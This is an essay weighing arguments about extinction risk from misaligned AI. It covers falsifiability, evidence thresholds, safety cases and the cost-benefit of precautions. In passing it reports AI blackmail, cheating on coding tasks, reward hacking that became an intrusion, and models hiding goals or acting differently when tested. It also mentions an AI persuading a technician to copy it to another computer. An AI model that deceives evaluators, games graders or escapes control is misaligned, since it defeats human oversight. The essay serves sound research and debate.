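The fourth requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Engineers can learn about a full-sized aircraft from a small model in a wind tunnel because they know which quantities have to match for the air to behave the same way. Nobody knows what would have to match for us to learn how a superintelligence would behave by testing today's AI. In its research agenda, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, says we still know little about "which interventions remain effective as AI systems become more capable". A reason to apply a finding to superintelligence could be a trend that has held through several generations of models, and an explanation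 of why it should continue. People without such a reason usually describe an experiment and then ask us to imagine a smarter version of the same AI.

People will also react to what they see. An argument leaves this out if it assumes that AI will improve for ten more years while its developers keep using the safety methods of 2026. People may well fail to react, as OpenAI's staff did when they let a test continue after an alert in June, but then the argument needs a reason why they would keep failing.

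The last requirement lets us find out if the argument is wrong. The argument doesn't meet it if its proponents count a model's bad behavior as proof that it is misaligned and its good behavior as proof that it is hiding something.

### What sceptics owe

People who say that the risk is negligible are also making a strong claim, so they should meet the same requirements. Suppose that by "negligible" they mean a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that AI causes human extinction this century. They need only one of the five premises to be false, but they have to be extremely confident that at least one is. If they doubt all five equally, they have to give each a probability below 16%, assuming the earlier ones are true. A sceptic who gives each premise 30% instead gets an overall chance of about 0.24%, or 1 in 400, which is 24 times their limit.

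Sceptics also have to assume that past findings will apply to advanced AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* notes that sceptics disagree about why AI will be safe. Some think that alignment is easy, while others think that it may be hard but that controlling AI is easy. Both groups expect developers to test AI and fix its faults, as engineers have done with other technologies. Testing has worked well for those technologies, but a car can't recognise a crash test and behave differently in it. Sceptics therefore need a reason to think that testing will still work on AI systems that can recognise tests and change their behaviour.

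Sceptics should also say who would stop a dangerous AI, how those people would notice it in time, and what evidence would change a sceptic's mind. For example, a sceptic might agree to worry more if a safety method that worked on one generation of models failed on the next. A sceptic who dismisses every experiment as artificial and every real incident as harmless holds a view that is as hard to refute as the one they are criticising.

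Somebody who thinks that the risk is between 1% and 20% owes less than either side, because they claim to know less.

### Whether anyone can test the extinction argument

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares fail the last requirement. The three writers founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They agree that demanding an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should also make predictions about weaker systems, and that otherwise it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

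In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the behavior of present systems, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what we should expect if AI has "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behavior is recognisably human, and also rare. They compare suspecting that a friendly AI is only pretending with suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. Either is possible, they say, but we shouldn't believe it without specific evidence.

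In the line-by-line reply *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers that some models have been obsessed with spirals, which is hard to explain as a human drive. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, since ordinary people have taken part in genocide. S.K. also argues that present AI systems aren't plotting to kill us because none could survive without people, so they would have nothing to gain.

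The comparison with cookies is weaker than it looks, because nobody repeatedly trained the colleague to seem friendly. But if, as S.K. says, a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, then both sides should expect good behavior today, and seeing it is little evidence either way. Defenders who say this can't also treat bad behavior today as strong confirmation, because whenever one result would make a claim more likely, the opposite result has to make it less likely.

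Whether a prediction tests a claim also depends on what the rival claim predicts. Defenders did expect AI to become general and to act as an agent, and people who thought neither would happen were wrong. But those developments can't help us choose between Yudkowsky and a sceptic who expected the same kind of AI and thinks it will be safe.

In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one reader compares predictions about AI to climate forecasts. A forecast for 2100 doesn't have to predict tomorrow's weather, but we would be suspicious if it implied nothing about 2040 or 2070. Anyone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill us must think they understand how AI develops, so they should be able to predict something about the models of 2027 and 2028. We should expect much less from a person who says 10% because they don't know what will happen. The charge of making no near-term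 predictions is therefore serious for Yudkowsky and Soares but not for Hubinger.

A commenter replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, so we have to rely on logic. This is a fair reason to use theory, but a valid argument can't make us more confident in its conclusion than we are in its premises taken together. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* accepts that the extinction argument is unfalsifiable, points out that this doesn't make it wrong, and puts existential risk at about 10%.

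Barnett and colleagues also have a theory that is easier to test. They expect AI to pass through a long middle period in which it is neither powerless nor able to defeat everyone, much like Microsoft today, and they think developers will use this period to find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection by comparing AI to dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether raising them slowly would help. Their own evidence is better, because language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI fixed one problem after another.

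If this theory is right, serious misbehavior should become rarer as developers learn. The attack on Hugging Face came eight months after the essay and was more serious than earlier cases of cheating, so it counts somewhat against the theory. OpenAI's finding that it could reduce such intrusions by more than 99% supports the theory. Barnett and colleagues had also named reward hacking, or cheating the grader, as one of the more plausible future risks, and the attack began as reward hacking. But Yudkowsky and Soares can also say that they expected AI to use means nobody had authorised. Neither side gave a probability for such an event beforehand, so we can't say whose theory did better.

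### One premise worked through

Premise 2 depends on the claim that unintended goals persist through safety training, and that more capable models pursue them more consistently and in more kinds of situations.

| Observation | Effect on the claim | Possible before superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| After the same safety training, each stronger generation shows more of the same unintended goal | Raises it | Yes |
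| Developers train a goal away, and it comes back in new situations | Raises it | Yes |
| An AI that people can no longer correct pursues an unintended goal openly | Raises it | No |
| Safety training removes such goals more completely from each stronger generation | Lowers it | Yes |
| Stronger models still fail inconsistently on long tasks, even when developers combine many attempts | Lowers it | Yes |
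| An AI that people can no longer correct goes on accepting correction | Lowers it | No |

Researchers can look for four of these now, and the results would be more useful if both sides wrote down their expectations first. Suppose a defender gives a 70% chance that unintended goals will become more common over the next two generations of AI models, and a sceptic gives 20%. A reader who thinks the defender's claim is 30% likely, and trusts both people to report what their own theory implies, should raise that to 60% if the goals become more common and lower it to about 14% if they don't.

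Even a clear trend could mislead us. Suppose tests find an unintended goal in 8% of runs with one generation of models, then 4%, 2% and 1% with the next three. This would be encouraging, unless a reliable method of reading the models' internal activity still found the goal in 8% of runs every time. The decline would then suggest that the models were getting better at hiding it.

Nobody can make the two most informative observations in advance, and one of them would come too late to help. Staged tests on weaker AI are the nearest substitute, provided the AI doesn't recognise them as tests.

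### What engineers have to show

Many regulators require the operator of a nuclear plant to produce a safety case before the plant can operate, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator has to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is, and explain what would prevent or contain it. Independent experts then try to find mistakes in the argument.

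Testing alone is rarely enough. If a system completes *n* independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Aviation regulators want any failure that would cause a crash to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would require flying an aircraft for over 300,000 years without such a failure. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and work out what happens when several fail together. They also investigate every crash.

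AI developers have the tests but not much else. They can't measure the failure rate of each part, because the billions of numbers inside a model don't have separate functions that anyone fully understands. A million test runs without misbehavior would show only that the failure rate was probably below 3 in a million. A company that ran its agents ten million times a day could still have 30 failures daily, and even that estimate assumes that real use resembles the tests.

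*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides AI safety research into familiar engineering stages: specifying what a system is for, designing it, verifying that it works as specified, and monitoring it in use. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) wrote that nobody yet had a technical way to ensure that powerful AI would interact with the world as intended, and suggested combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) has a similar aim. Its founders, several of them cryptographers, say that testing "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent", and they want guarantees that people can analyse before a system is deployed.

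Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) was announced on 8 September 2026. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that it intends to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks. It will bring up to 30 mathematics professors at a time to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Tsimerman told Be Giant, in *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence". He wants to learn how to tell from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

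Success at this would help meet the two requirements that both sides find hardest: evidence about an AI's goals, and a reason to think that evidence applies to stronger systems. But MAISI's first full research semester doesn't begin until January 2027. MAISI also plans to skip academic peer review when speed matters, which makes sense for sharing ideas but not for checking a guarantee that lives depend on. And a proof covers only what its assumptions cover, so a proof that an AI can't leave its computer is no use if the AI can persuade a technician to copy it to another one.

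The lack of a safety case for superintelligence doesn't show that it would kill us, just as a bridge that nobody has checked may stand for a century. But we would still be right to keep people off the bridge until somebody had checked it.

### Believing the claim and taking precautions

People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. In the same way, it can make sense to take precautions against extinction while thinking it unlikely. On a simple view, a precaution is worth taking if

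*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of extinction without the precaution, *r* is the share of that risk it removes, *L* is the loss if extinction happens, and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose *p* is only 1%, and a $100 billion safety program would remove a tenth of the risk. Counting only people alive today, the program would save 1% × 10% × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. The US Department of Transportation considers it worth spending more than $13 million to prevent one death. By that standard, the program would be worth its cost even if the chance of extinction were 1 in 100,000.

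That last result should make us suspicious, because if such small probabilities are enough, anybody can justify anything by inventing one. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet, and however unlikely you think this is, the stranger can always name a larger number of victims. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts probabilities of doom with the work of John Graunt, who used London's parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Nobody can check a figure of 1 in 100,000 for extinction by AI the way anyone could check Graunt's figure against those records.

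We can also invent tiny probabilities that count against the program. Perhaps it would delay an AI that could have stopped a deadly plague, and so add a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the program removes a risk of one in a million, and the two cancel out. But if *p* is 1%, the program removes a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the invented risk hardly matters. The calculation is therefore useful only when the risk removed is much larger than the risks we could invent in reply.

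The median estimates of 3% from AI specialists and 5% from AI researchers are large enough to pass this test, though the survey behind the 5% also covered disempowerment. The value of *r* is often more uncertain than that of *p*, because nobody knows how much of the risk a given program would remove.

The more harm a precaution does, the more reliable these numbers have to be. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI would prevent one death in twenty, delaying it by a year would lead to about three million deaths. A delay that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth it if *p* were 1%, but not if it were 0.1%. This is why two people with the same probability can support different policies. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* puts the risk at about 10% and supports more alignment research and some regulation, but doubts that campaigning for a pause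 would work.

Less burdensome precautions take much less evidence to justify, and some would also produce more evidence. If governments required companies to report incidents that hurt nobody, and to let outside researchers study a misbehaving model before shutting it down, we would learn more about premises 2 and 3 whether or not the danger is real.
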